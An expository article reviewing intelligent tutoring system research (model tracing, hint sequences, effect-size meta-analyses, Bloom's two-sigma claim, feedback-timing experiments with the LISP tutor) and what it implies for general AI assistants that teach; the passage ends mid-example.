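# What Intelligent Tutoring Systems Teach About How AI Assistants Should Treat Learners

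## How intelligent tutoring systems and general assistants work

An intelligent tutoring system is a computer program that guides a student step by step through problems in a defined subject, such as school algebra or introductory physics, and adapts to that student. The idea dates from around 1970, when a few researchers set out to imitate human tutors with artificial intelligence, as Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson recount in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. By the late 1980s, some high-school classes were using these systems. The programs were also useful for research. Because software can repeat a lesson more exactly than a teacher can, researchers could change one feature, such as the timing of a correction or the wording of a hint, and measure what students learned.

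Many people now learn with general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. These are AI systems, based on large language models, that answer requests on any subject from learners and non-learners alike. Their makers have to decide how an assistant should treat a student who asks for the solution to a homework problem. The tutoring experiments are evidence on that decision, but they tested programs with one subject, a stock of ready-made problems and the same goal for every student. Findings that depended on those conditions apply less to general assistants.

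### One algebra problem in a Cognitive Tutor

The Cognitive Tutors are a family of systems from Carnegie Mellon University. Work on the first two, for geometry proofs and the programming language LISP, began in 1983, and an algebra tutor followed. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) explain in *Cognitive Tutors* that every tutor must contain a model that can solve each problem in the ways a student is supposed to. The model is a set of production rules, which are if-then rules that connect a goal to an action. A rule for simple equations might be "If the goal is to find x, and one side is a number plus a term containing x, then subtract that number from both sides."

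*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes an algebra tutor whose screen shows a problem in several parts, a table to fill in, a graph and a window for solving equations. Suppose a student has worked out the equation 2 + 3x = 20 from the problem's story. If the student then types 3x = 18, that is a step, meaning one action toward the solution that the tutor can check. Clicking the help button doesn't count as a step because it adds nothing to the solution.

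The tutor checks each line a student enters against stored solution steps, a method researchers call model tracing. The software has already generated these steps by running its production rules to solve the problem in every way its authors accept. When the student enters 3x = 18, the tutor finds the matching step, marks the line correct and credits the student with the rule that produced it.

Now suppose the student types 5x = 20. The student has added the 2 to the 3 as if both multiplied x, and will end up with x = 4, which makes the left side of the original equation 14 instead of 20. Tutor developers collect common mistakes and write "buggy" rules that deliberately generate the same wrong steps. Each rule has a message explaining the mistake. If a buggy rule yields 5x = 20, the tutor can display that rule's message. Otherwise, it can only flag the line as an error.

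VanLehn invented a hint sequence for this case. The early hints ask whether it was right to add 2 and 3, the middle ones explain that multiplication comes before addition and that the 2 has to come off first, and the last one gives the line to enter, 3x = 20 − 2. A last hint that gives the answer to the step is called a bottom-out hint. In the real algebra tutor, the student can click for a hint at any time and also gets one after two wrong attempts in a row.

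The tutor uses a method called knowledge tracing to keep a running estimate of the probability that the student has learned each small skill in the unit, and it displays these estimates as bars. When the student finishes a problem, the tutor chooses another that requires a few skills whose bars are still short. Once all the bars have turned gold, the student moves to the next unit.

Matching steps to solutions gets hard when a problem can be solved in many ways. Anderson and colleagues at first kept the search manageable by making students stay on solution paths that the rules could generate, and by having the tutor ask what they meant whenever a step was ambiguous. In one sample session with the LISP tutor, a student writing a short counting program starts to create a variable, and the tutor shows a menu of two purposes the variable could serve. Later versions let students leave these paths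 for a while. But both designs could establish what the student was trying to do because their designers had worked out the possible intentions beforehand.

### Two loops and the skills they track

VanLehn sorts all of this into two loops. The inner loop runs once per step and helps the student within a problem. It marks the step, explains errors, hints at what to do next, and updates the estimate of what the student knows. In some systems it also includes a review of the whole solution afterwards. The outer loop runs once per problem and selects the next one. Older teaching software that marks only final answers has only an outer loop. VanLehn calls a program an intelligent tutoring system only if it has an inner loop.

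Outer loops can be very simple. Andes, a tutor for college physics, lets students pick problems from a menu because instructors wanted to set their own homework. Other systems go through a fixed list, or keep assigning problems from one unit until the student has mastered it. The algebra tutor chooses each problem by the skills it exercises, which is the most complex of the four designs VanLehn describes. This design helps little when a class has to move through the course together, and VanLehn calls it a common mistake to build a complex outer loop and then discover that instructors can't use it.

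The small skills that the tutor tracks are called knowledge components. A knowledge component can be a fact, concept, principle or procedure. Nobody can observe one directly, so the tutor records the student's steps on a set of related tasks and infers from them whether the student has it. A single step may draw on several components. In an example VanLehn gives from Andes, a car starts from rest and accelerates steadily to 10 metres per second in 3 seconds, and the student has to find the distance it travels. The equation d = (v/2) × t gives 15 metres. It combines three pieces of physics: a car starting from rest has an initial velocity of zero, average velocity under constant acceleration is halfway between the initial and final velocities, and distance is average velocity times time. If the student writes a wrong equation, the tutor has to work out which piece was missing.

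Designers partly choose how finely to divide a subject. They track rounding as a separate component if they want to teach it, and leave it out if they expect students to catch their own rounding errors. Data can still show that a division is wrong. If a component is a real unit of skill, the time a student needs to apply it should fall smoothly with practice. In VanLehn's illustration, it falls from 50 seconds to 25, 12, 6 and 3. A jump in the time partway through suggests that the designers have misdescribed the skill.

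Koedinger and Aleven, in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, report several discoveries from the logs of Cognitive Tutors. One was that students had more trouble using an area formula backward than forward, but only when working backward required a difficult operation, such as taking a square root to find a circle's radius from its area. Students learned more from a redesigned tutor that gave backward practice on circles and skipped it for other shapes.

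### Other families, and what their builders had to supply

Like the Cognitive Tutors, Andes marks each step, coloring correct steps green and wrong ones red, but it can't store every correct line in advance. A student can combine N basic physics equations to derive roughly 2^N others. With 20 basic equations, that is about a million, so Andes needs separate algebra software to judge equations it hasn't stored.

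Constraint-based tutors don't need a list of every acceptable solution. SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to write database queries, stores one correct solution to each problem but checks the student's work against a set of constraints. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a condition that the work must then satisfy. For example, if a query retrieves certain fields, one constraint requires it to name the table that contains them. Many of the constraints refer to the stored solution. SQL-Tutor accepts any answer that breaks no constraint, whereas the algebra tutor treats any step it cannot recognize as an error. SQL-Tutor therefore handles unusual but valid ideas better, but it may miss unusual mistakes.

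ASSISTments is a free web platform for mathematics homework. Teachers assign the problems, and the program marks answers immediately. For many problems, it also offers hints or splits the question into smaller ones. AutoTutor teaches through typed conversation. It asks a question, such as whether a truck or a car suffers the greater impact in a head-on collision, and compares the wording of the student's reply with statements that a good answer should include and with a few common misconceptions.

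All of these systems depend on a lot of prior human work. The subject has to be limited, or the authors could never finish writing the rules, constraints or expected statements. The interface has to break a solution into steps that software can check. Experts have to write the hints, and before writing error messages they must watch students make mistakes and work out why. Someone also has to write the problems. VanLehn estimates that a 13-week course with ten problems a week needs at least 130, and perhaps 500 if the outer loop is to have enough to choose from. Software can speed up some of this work. One author wrote 200 problems for SQL-Tutor in about three hours, using software that generated the queries.

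The builders also had to know what the student was supposed to learn. This requirement is easy to overlook because a school course already sets the learning goals. Under VanLehn's definition, a step is incorrect only if the tutor should say something about it to meet its current teaching objectives. When Sherlock, a tutor for repairing Air Force electronics, was built, instructors at two bases disagreed about which repair steps were correct because they weighed the technician's time and the cost of spare parts differently. Sherlock's messages therefore describe a step's costs and mention what some experts would do, but never call the step wrong.

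### How a general assistant gets its behavior

A developer builds a general assistant by training a large language model on a vast body of text and then training it further toward the behavior the developer wants. The assistant can solve 2 + 3x = 20 and explain the solution at whatever length the user likes, though nobody wrote production rules for it or prepared that problem in advance.

Developers publish documents describing the behavior they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and lists reasons why models miss it. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may apply what it learned to new situations in ways nobody intended. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not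 always live up to its constitution. A Cognitive Tutor always gives the bottom-out hint last if its designers programmed it to, whereas a written rule that an assistant should hint before it answers only makes that order more likely.

The documents also specify whose instructions the model should follow. OpenAI sets a small number of hard rules that apply to everyone and a larger number of defaults that apply until someone changes them. Within those limits, developers who build products on the model can give it instructions, usually in a system prompt, a text the model receives before the user's first message. Users then direct the work. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's constitution distinguishes three similar parties: Anthropic, the "operators" who build on its models, and end users.

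A school or company can therefore set an assistant to a tutoring mode, in which it coaches students and holds back full solutions. In *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) observe that today's conversational tutors tend to rely on the language model's default behavior and a carefully written prompt, sometimes with extra training, and that their builders have mostly ignored the lessons of earlier tutoring systems.

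Outside a tutoring mode, an assistant's default behavior determines how it treats a learner. In October 2026, with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one is faithfulness to human intent, which includes helping people pursue what matters to them, and another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These two values can conflict when a student wants tonight's homework done.

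| | Intelligent tutoring system | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One, which the designers chose | Any |
| What the user enters | Steps, in an interface built for the problem | Free text |
| The user's goal | The goal of the course | Unknown unless someone states it |
| Order of work | A curriculum of prepared problems | Whatever the user asks next |
| Same input twice | Same analysis | Possibly a different reply |

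Mishra (2026), in *Large Language Models and Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, puts most weight on the last row of this table. Language models make things up and vary their answers even to identical prompts, so Mishra would leave structured learning to tutoring systems and use language models for open-ended exploration. In a subject like school algebra, where an assistant can solve the problems well enough, this variability is probably a less serious obstacle than not knowing the user's goal. A request to solve 2 + 3x = 20 may come from a student meeting equations for the first time, a parent checking homework or an engineer in the middle of a calculation. Holding back the answer might help the student but would only annoy the other two. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. Without a teaching objective, an assistant can't apply VanLehn's definition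 of an incorrect step or any rule about how much help is too much.

### How to read the experiments

Students usually do better on a problem while a program is helping them, so their performance with help is a poor measure of what they have learned. Someone who clicks through to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, on every step will finish every problem but may remember none of it. Researchers therefore measure learning with an unaided test, which students take without the tutor or assistant. Anderson and colleagues, for example, gave their geometry students a pencil-and-paper test of proof skills.

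Researchers still have to compare a good score on that test with the scores of a group that didn't use the tutor, and the two groups have to be alike at the start. If students choose for themselves whether to use a tutor, the keener ones may choose it and would have scored higher anyway. Random assignment lets chance decide who gets the tutor, so keenness, ability and everything else even out if the groups are large enough. Researchers often have to assign whole classes or schools instead of individual students, and then they need many classes or schools. Where random assignment is impossible, they adjust for differences they can measure, but this can't remove differences that nobody recorded. In their geometry study, Anderson and colleagues compared classes that had the same teacher and adjusted for each student's algebra grade from the year before.

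To compare results from different tests, researchers convert them to effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. If the tutor group averages 65 points, the comparison group averages 60, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5. If scores also follow the usual bell curve, an average student in the tutor group scored higher than about 69 percent of the comparison group. With an effect size of 1, the figure is about 84 percent. The effect size always depends on what the comparison group did, so the same tutor may have a large effect compared with homework without feedback but a much smaller one compared with another good tutor.

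Effect size also depends on who took the test. The same five-point gain gives an effect size of 1 in a class whose scores have a standard deviation of only 5. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues considered such figures "virtually meaningless except to establish the direction of the difference". They preferred to set a level of mastery and compare how long each group took to reach it. Few school studies can do that, because schools set how long students spend on a topic.

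## How much the systems taught and how that was measured

For years, researchers believed that, compared with teaching the same content without a tutor, simple teaching software raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, an intelligent tutoring system by about 1, and a human tutor by about 2. A gain of 2 standard deviations would put an average student above about 98 percent of the comparison group. VanLehn checked these beliefs in a 2011 review of experiments and found a gain of 0.76 for intelligent tutoring systems, somewhat less than expected, and 0.79 for human tutors, much less than expected.

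### Where the two standard deviations came from

The figure for human tutors comes from "The 2 Sigma Problem", a 1984 essay by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom (sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation). Bloom wrote that tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations and challenged educators to find an affordable method that came close. Software developers took up the challenge, and in 2023 Sal Khan of Khan Academy promoted Khanmigo, a tutor based on a language model, in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

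Almost all of Bloom's evidence came from the dissertations of two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, which Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* examines in detail. They randomly assigned children in grades 4, 5 and 8 to whole-class teaching, tutoring or "mastery learning", which is whole-class teaching with extra quizzes and corrections. The younger children studied probability and the older ones cartography, because both topics were new to them. After three weeks, the tutored children's average score was two standard deviations above the whole-class group's.

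But the tutored children also got feedback and extra quizzes that the whole-class group did not. Those who scored below 80 percent on a unit quiz in Anania's experiment, or below 90 percent in Burke's, received feedback on the concepts they had missed and took a second quiz with new questions. In the third week of Anania's experiment, tutored students scored 30 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first. Burke estimated that the corrections and retests added about an hour of instruction a week.

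The mastery-learning group had the quizzes and corrections but no tutor. Education Next puts that group 1.1 standard deviations above the whole-class group, and *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) puts it 1.2 above. That leaves 0.8 or 0.9 of the tutored group's two-standard-deviation lead for the tutors. Even that is probably too high for tutoring in general, because Anania and Burke trained their tutors carefully, replaced class time with tutoring, and tested students only on the three weeks' material. In 2020, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan pooled 96 randomized studies of tutoring and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, with no study reaching two.

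So more than half of Bloom's effect came from checking what students had learned and making them correct their mistakes before they moved on. A Cognitive Tutor does something similar when it keeps a student on a unit until all the skill bars are gold.

### How finely a tutor should respond

VanLehn also tested a popular explanation of why human tutors should be better, based on how much work a student does before the tutor can respond. With an answer-based tutor, the student solves the problem on paper, enters the final answer and gets feedback on it. A step-based tutor responds to each line of the solution, as the algebra tutor does. A substep-based tutor can also discuss the reasoning behind a line, usually in typed conversation. A human tutor can step in at any moment.

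There is good reason to expect smaller units to work better. A student who learns only that the final answer is wrong may have to search ten lines for the mistake, instead of just the third line if the tutor marks that one wrong. A hint about the final answer may also leave the student many steps to work out, whereas a hint about the next line only has to help the student reach that line.

VanLehn's talk *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (2011) gives the results for every pairing of methods. In the table below, a positive number means the method named first did better. The last column gives the share of individual results that were statistically reliable, meaning unlikely to have arisen by chance alone.

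| Method | Compared with | Average effect size | Number of results | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | No tutoring | 0.79 | 10 | 80% |
| Step-based tutor | No tutoring | 0.76 | 28 | 68% |
| Substep-based tutor | No tutoring | 0.40 | 26 | 54% |
| Answer-based tutor | No tutoring | 0.31 | 165 | 40% |
| Human tutor | Answer-based tutor | −0.04 | 1 | 0% |
| Step-based tutor | Answer-based tutor | 0.40 | 2 | 50% |
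| Substep-based tutor | Answer-based tutor | 0.32 | 6 | 33% |
| Human tutor | Step-based tutor | 0.21 | 10 | 30% |
| Substep-based tutor | Step-based tutor | 0.16 | 11 | 0% |
| Human tutor | Substep-based tutor | −0.12 | 5 | 0% |

VanLehn concludes that tutoring is more effective when the tutor responds to each step rather than only to the answer, but that finer-grained tutoring adds little more. He calls this the interaction plateau. The evidence for the plateau is fairly direct, since 26 results compare human, substep-based and step-based tutors with one another and the average differences are small. There is less direct evidence that step-based tutors are better than answer-based ones. Only two results compare them directly, so the claim depends mostly on comparing average effects of 0.76 for step-based tutors and 0.31 for answer-based tutors, which come from different studies with different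 students and tests. The average for human tutors is also less certain because it depends partly on one of its ten studies. Kulik and Fletcher calculate that it falls from 0.79 to 0.68 without Anania's study.

Oddly, the table shows a smaller advantage over no tutoring for substep-based tutors, which can discuss a student's reasoning, than for simpler step-based tutors. Kulik and Fletcher trace this to the comparison groups. In several of the substep studies, the "untutored" students read text adapted from the tutor's own explanations, so they got much of the same teaching. When Kulik and Fletcher included only studies that compared tutors with conventional teaching, the average effect was 0.60 for step-based tutors and 0.63 for substep-based ones.

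One set of experiments on Andes, the physics tutor, compared two ways of responding to a student's conceptual error. The standard version displayed a short lesson of about 300 words. Another version, Andes-Atlas, taught the concept through questions. It might ask what quantity changes over time when something accelerates, wait for the student to type "velocity", and continue from there. The first study's results favored the dialogue, but the two versions did not have equal content. Three later studies found no advantage for the dialogue, and the results of one slightly favored the text. Those three had only 26, 21 and 12 students, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

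Human tutors may gain little from their flexibility because they seldom use it. VanLehn reports in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that they rarely ask questions that would expose a student's particular misconception. When researchers told tutors about those misconceptions, the tutors typically carried on as before and taught no better. Tutors also tend to take problems in a standard order, from easy to hard. Much of their work is giving hints and feedback, which a step-based program can also do.

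These results suggest that a general assistant in a tutoring mode should respond to each line of a student's work rather than wait for the final answer. They give much less support to questioning the student between lines. However, the results come from tasks whose steps an expert could list in advance. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, contrasts an essay on why the sky is blue with one on why the blues are popular. A tutoring system can check whether the essay on the sky mentions the scattering of short wavelengths, but it can help only with the mechanics of the essay on music, because nobody can anticipate the steps of the argument.

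### Researchers' own tests and standardized tests

The size of the effect depends heavily on who wrote the test. Kulik and Fletcher started their 2016 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, with about 550 reports on intelligent tutoring systems and kept 50. They required a comparison group with conventional teaching, the same test for both groups, and at least 30 minutes of instruction. They excluded studies if the groups differed by half a standard deviation or more at the start, or if the test reused questions from either group's lessons.

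Students who used a tutoring system scored higher than the comparison group in 46 of the 50 evaluations, and the median effect size was 0.66. In the 38 evaluations that used only local tests, usually written by the researchers or the course's staff, the average effect size was 0.73, which would put the average tutored student above about 77 percent of the comparison group. In the nine that used only standardized tests, such as state exams, the average was 0.13, which would put that student above about 55 percent.

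Other differences between the studies could explain part of this gap. Most of the standardized results came from large evaluations of Cognitive Tutor in American schools, while many of the local tests came from small studies in colleges. Across all the studies, those with up to 80 participants averaged 0.78 and those with more than 250 averaged 0.30. Kulik and Fletcher mostly counted each study equally, so an evaluation with 24 students weighed as much as one with 9,840. When they gave the larger studies more weight, the overall average fell to about 0.5.

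The gap between the two kinds of test remains even when the same students take both. In a 1997 evaluation of an early algebra tutor, the effect size was 0.99 on the researchers' problem-solving tests and 0.36 on standardized ones. A later evaluation with seventh graders found 0.71 on local problem-solving tests and 0.18 on multiple-choice questions from state, national and international assessments. Differences in school or sample size can't explain these gaps.

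Kulik and Fletcher think effects are larger on local tests mainly because standardized tests measure other things. The algebra tutor taught students to solve long problems, and multiple-choice exams give little credit for that. Another possibility is that people who believe in a program write tests that suit it. Comparing the two tests in the same classroom can't separate these explanations, because either one would produce a larger effect on the local test.

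Two evaluations of the Digital Tutor, which trained US Navy technicians, offer some evidence for Kulik and Fletcher's view. Outsiders wrote the tests, which included a four-hour written exam and an oral exam before a review board, but the tests still matched the job the course prepared people for. The effect sizes were 1.97 and 3.18, the largest in the set, even though the tutored groups had trained for less than half as many weeks. However, the evaluations had only 40 and 24 participants, and Fletcher led both.

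The choice of test also explains why reviewers have disagreed about Cognitive Tutor. Early reviews used local tests and reported effects of about 1, while later ones relied on standardized tests and found little or nothing. The local tests are the better guide to whether the tutor taught what it set out to teach. A school that will be judged by a state exam should expect an effect closer to 0.13.

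This problem matters less when researchers compare two versions of the same tutor, for instance with different hints. Both groups practice the same material, so a test that closely matches it gives neither an advantage. Researchers can therefore learn which hints work better even if neither version would raise state exam scores much.

### Why practice scores and approval are poor measures

Researchers rely on unaided tests because help can raise performance while reducing learning. Kulik and Fletcher, for example, excluded any measurement taken while students were still using the tutor. VanLehn notes that inexperienced human tutors sometimes prompt students too much, so the students make fewer errors but learn less. In Bastani and colleagues' trial of a language-model tutor, students with unrestricted help did better during practice but worse on the exam, which they took without it.

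An unaided test on the same afternoon can still overstate learning, because a student may remember a procedure for an hour and forget it by the following week. A delayed test, given days or weeks later, measures what students retain. In a transfer test, students apply what they learned to a different kind of problem, which is difficult for someone who has only memorized a procedure.

An experiment with a tutor called Pyrenees tested whether a problem-solving strategy learned in one subject would transfer to another. Pyrenees required students to work backward from the quantity they wanted. They chose a principle that contained it, wrote the equation, added any new unknowns to their list of goals, and repeated this until no goals were left. One group learned probability this way while another used a version of Andes that taught no particular strategy. Both groups then studied physics with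 ordinary Andes. VanLehn reports that the Pyrenees group finished 1.17 standard deviations ahead in probability and 1.28 ahead in physics, where nobody had taught the strategy. A probability test alone would not have shown that these students had learned something they could use in another subject.

Students' opinions are a poor substitute for any of these tests. Tutors often ask "Do you understand?", and the students who most need help are the least likely to say no. In research that VanLehn describes, Chi and colleagues recorded what students said about their own understanding as they studied worked examples, then grouped the students by how much they learned. Negative remarks, such as admitting confusion about a particular point, made up 45 percent of the good learners' comments on their understanding but only 15 percent of the poor learners'. Graesser and colleagues found the same pattern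 when tutors asked students directly. Students in a study of the LISP tutor also misjudged how much they had learned.

Teaching that sounds encouraging doesn't necessarily work better either. Kluger and DeNisi pooled hundreds of experiments on feedback and found that praise had a small negative effect on performance (−0.17).

### How developers train and judge language-model tutors

Developers of language models often rely on people's preferences, a kind of evidence that tutoring researchers learned to distrust. In a common training method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that it rates highly. This process doesn't require testing whether anyone learned from the replies. If the raters are learners, they may prefer a clear, complete solution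 that leaves them nothing to do. Experienced teachers are better judges of an explanation, but they are still predicting its effect on a student.

Developers and researchers use similar judgments to evaluate finished tutors. Google Research compared five AI systems for learning by asking expert tutors which they preferred, and Vanacore and colleagues point out that this did not measure the systems' impact. In another project, Google DeepMind's education model, LearnLM, drafted messages for tutoring chats on the learning platform Eedi, and human tutors checked each message before a student saw it. More than three quarters of the drafts needed no major revision. That is a good result for the writing, but a tutor can approve a message even when a different one would have taught the student more. Vanacore and colleagues take the rest as a sign that even a specially trained model may need human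 oversight to decide what a student needs.

Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for AI models, are cheaper to run. The one from AI-for-Education.org scores models on pedagogy exams. According to Vanacore and colleagues, later research found that even the models with the highest scores had difficulty interpreting real educational dialogue. A model can evidently correctly answer an exam question about how to handle a misconception and still fail to identify one in what a student types.

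A few trials have measured effects on real students. Vanacore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in a Harvard physics course, where a chat tutor with detailed course content in its prompt improved performance and engagement. A preliminary study of Rori, a math tutor on WhatsApp, found a moderate positive effect on math skills. In a large randomized trial, a language model suggested replies to human tutors as they worked, and the tutors' students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a knowledge component. These trials tested particular products, so they don't show whether a preference rating or an exam score predicts learning. To find that out, researchers would have to give students several models with different scores and see whether students learned more from the higher-scoring ones.

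Trials with real students are slow and expensive, so some developers use simulated students instead. A language model plays the student, and the developer trains the tutor through reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the student improves. Developers can run thousands of these sessions without giving real students bad lessons.

Language models are often too competent to imitate students convincingly. In *BEAGLE*, Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to act as a novice programmer writing a physics simulation. With a plain prompt, it solved the task in all 50 runs, took six steps on average, and skipped most of the repeated debugging that real students go through.

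Their own system, BEAGLE, makes the simulated student less capable. A separate controller, fitted to logs of nine real sessions, determines when the student plans, writes code or debugs. The system also uses a form of knowledge tracing to track what the student knows, and marks some knowledge components as completely missing. One part of the system sets the student's plan and another writes the code, so that the model doesn't fix mistakes it was supposed to make. BEAGLE solved the task in only 10 percent of runs and usually needed nearly all of the 30 steps allowed. When 71 people tried to tell its work from real students' work, they were right 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance.

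A simulated student can look real without learning as a real one does. In BEAGLE, practice alone can never restore a missing knowledge component; the student needs a hint about it. A tutor trained on such students would learn to give that hint because the designers built in the need for it. With a real student, a tutor has to find out whether a hint or more time to think would work better, and the simulation can't show which.

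Students' learning can also serve as the reward for training a tutor, as an experiment with the physics tutor Cordillera showed years before today's language models. At many points in a problem, Cordillera could either ask the student for the next step or state it. According to VanLehn, researchers first had it choose at random with 64 students and measured how much each student's test score improved. They then used reinforcement learning to find the pattern of choices associated with the largest gains. A new group of 29 students taught with that pattern gained 0.84 standard deviations more than the original group. The two groups studied at different times, so differences between the students may account for some of the gap.

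This method was practical because Cordillera taught one subject and chose between only two actions, and every student took a test at the end. A general assistant can reply in countless ways, and its developer finds out almost at once whether the user liked the reply but rarely finds out what the user could do the following week.

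## Feedback on errors: timing and content

When a student gets a step wrong, a tutor that responds to every step can interrupt at once or wait. Its feedback can simply mark the step wrong, explain the error, or say what to aim for instead. The designers of the Cognitive Tutors started with a firm view on timing, which they took from a theory of learning and then tested on students learning to program.

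### Why the first tutors corrected errors at once

The LISP tutor followed a student's program almost symbol by symbol. If the student typed something the tutor's rules could not produce, the standard version interrupted, displayed a message, deleted the error and prompted the student to try again. A student who made the same type of error three times, or two mistakes the tutor did not recognize, got the correct next step with an explanation.

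This design followed from ACT*, a theory of skill learning that John Anderson published in 1983. According to ACT*, a beginner starts with facts, such as what a LISP function does, and laboriously applies them to a problem. The mind then builds if-then rules from its record of the steps it has just taken. If a student makes a mistake and keeps working for five minutes before finding it, the student has to connect useful steps that are far apart in that record. Immediate correction keeps those steps close together.

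In Anderson's later revision of the theory, ACT-R, learners build rules by examining the finished solution, so it doesn't matter how long they took to reach it or how many mistakes they made along the way. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this removed the main theoretical reason for immediate feedback, which had been the most controversial of their eight design principles. The remaining reasons were practical, since immediate feedback reduces the time students spend stuck and makes their work easier for the tutor to interpret.

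### Four versions of the LISP tutor

*The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program* (Corbett and Anderson, 1990) compared four versions of the tutor in a class of 55 students. The first was the standard version, which corrected errors immediately. The second displayed unrecognized code in bold but let students fix it, ask for an explanation or carry on. The third checked code only when a student asked, and then explained the first error it found. The fourth gave no help, although students in every group could run their code to see whether it worked.

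Each student used one version for the first two lessons, which had 20 exercises in all. Students with the second and third versions had to solve each exercise before moving on. Those without help could give up after five attempts, and the tutor then showed them a correct solution. Everyone rated the lessons and then took an unaided test on paper.

| | Immediate correction | Errors flagged | Feedback on demand | No help |
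|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 55% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Test score, adjusted for ability | 61% | 75% | 71% | 67% |
| Minutes per exercise, adjusted for ability | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Difficulty rating (7 = challenging) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| "How well did you learn?" (7 = very well) | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Correlation of that rating with test score | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

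The differences in test scores and times were not statistically reliable. Dropouts and absences also left the groups poorly matched, so Corbett and Anderson adjusted for ability using four later tests, taken after everyone had switched to the standard tutor. With about 14 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it is weak evidence that all four versions taught equally well. But it does not support the prediction that immediate correction would teach the most, since that group had the lowest average even after the adjustment.

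In the tutor's records, students who were corrected immediately typed the right symbol 83 percent of the time the first time they needed a particular rule, compared with about 60 percent in the other groups. They were also slower, and by the fifth use of a rule they still took 8.9 seconds, while the others took 3.0 to 4.9. Corbett and Anderson suggest that these students became cautious because the tutor reacted so strongly to each mistake.

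Help also seems to have mattered more to weaker students. Scores on the first test and the later tests were much more closely related among students who had worked without help, and the line relating them was almost twice as steep for that group as for the group with immediate correction.

Students who got less help found the exercises easier, though this difference was only marginally reliable. Corbett and Anderson argue that exercises feel hard when the tutor keeps pointing out students' mistakes, regardless of how much effort the exercises take. The students without help were also the most confident that they had learned the material, but their confidence was only weakly related to their scores.

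Corbett and Anderson conclude that immediate feedback gave students a more realistic view of what they knew. The results for the on-demand group only partly fit this conclusion. Only 3 of its 11 students ever asked the tutor to check their code, yet the group's ratings of their own learning tracked their scores as well as any other group's did. Their difficulty ratings, however, were almost unrelated to their scores, as in the group that got no feedback. The clearest result is that students who got no feedback judged their own learning poorly.

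### The same comparison with harder exercises

A longer study took students through five lessons, starting with the introduction and ending with recursion, a difficult topic in which a function calls itself. Every student attempted the same exercises with one of the four versions, then took one test on paper and another on a computer. Anderson and colleagues report average scores of 55 percent with immediate correction, 55 percent with flagged errors and 58 percent with feedback on demand. The group without feedback averaged 43 percent and did reliably worse than the other three on both tests.

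Students with immediate correction finished first, followed by the flagging group and then the on-demand group. Students without feedback took about three times as long as those with immediate correction. *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring* (Corbett and Anderson, 2001) also reports that immediate correction was fastest and that the three groups with feedback did equally well on tests.

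This is consistent with the 1990 experiment. In the first two lessons, most students could eventually write a working program without help, and those who gave up saw a correct one. In the longer study, the group without feedback failed to solve a quarter of the exercises, while students in the other groups all reached a working solution to every one. Anderson and colleagues conclude that test scores depend mainly on which exercises a student has solved and understood. They think students without feedback might have scored as well as the others if they had spent enough time to solve every exercise, though the study did not test this.

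The threefold saving in time is substantial. Koedinger and Aleven cite the 2001 paper among the evidence that adapting instruction to the student makes Cognitive Tutors more effective. The paper supports giving feedback on steps over giving none. It also shows that immediate correction gets students through the same exercises sooner than feedback on demand, but not that it teaches them more. If a class has a fixed number of hours, the time saved may be reason enough to use immediate correction, because students can spend it on more exercises.

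### What happens when the feedback stops

If a tutor points out every mistake immediately, the student never has to look for one. In 1989, Schmidt, Young and colleagues reported this drawback in the learning of physical movements. People who got feedback quickly performed better while it continued, but those who got it later did better after it stopped. They proposed that learners come to depend on quick feedback and don't develop the skills they need without it, such as noticing and fixing their own errors. This explanation is called the guidance hypothesis.

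In *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, Schooler and Anderson looked for this effect in three small experiments with LISP beginners. Participants practiced with immediate or delayed feedback on one day, then solved new problems in a second session without feedback from the tutor.

In the first experiment, the immediate-feedback group finished practice in 40 percent less time and did just as well in the second session. But the "delayed" feedback came with little delay. It appeared as soon as participants completed an expression, by which point they had corrected only 7 percent of their errors themselves.

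In the second experiment, with 32 participants, the tutor gave the delayed group feedback only after they pressed a key to submit a solution. This group now corrected 37 percent of its own errors during practice. The immediate group again finished practice sooner, by 18 percent, but did much worse in the second session. It made 45 errors on average and took about 29 minutes, compared with 22 errors and about 19 minutes for the delayed group.

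The third experiment, with another 32 participants, gave a similar result. The immediate group made 34 errors in the second session, and the delayed group made 18. The delayed group also corrected 34 percent of its errors without help, compared with 14 percent for the immediate group. It spent longer on the first step of each solution, perhaps because its members were planning.

A transcript of one participant, RM, suggests another way interruptions may harm learning. RM had to extract the second item from the list (q a r s). The solution is to use "tail" to remove the first item, leaving (a r s), and then "head" to return the first item of the remaining list, "a". RM thought of using tail first and typed it first. But LISP applies the innermost function first, so head has to be typed before tail.

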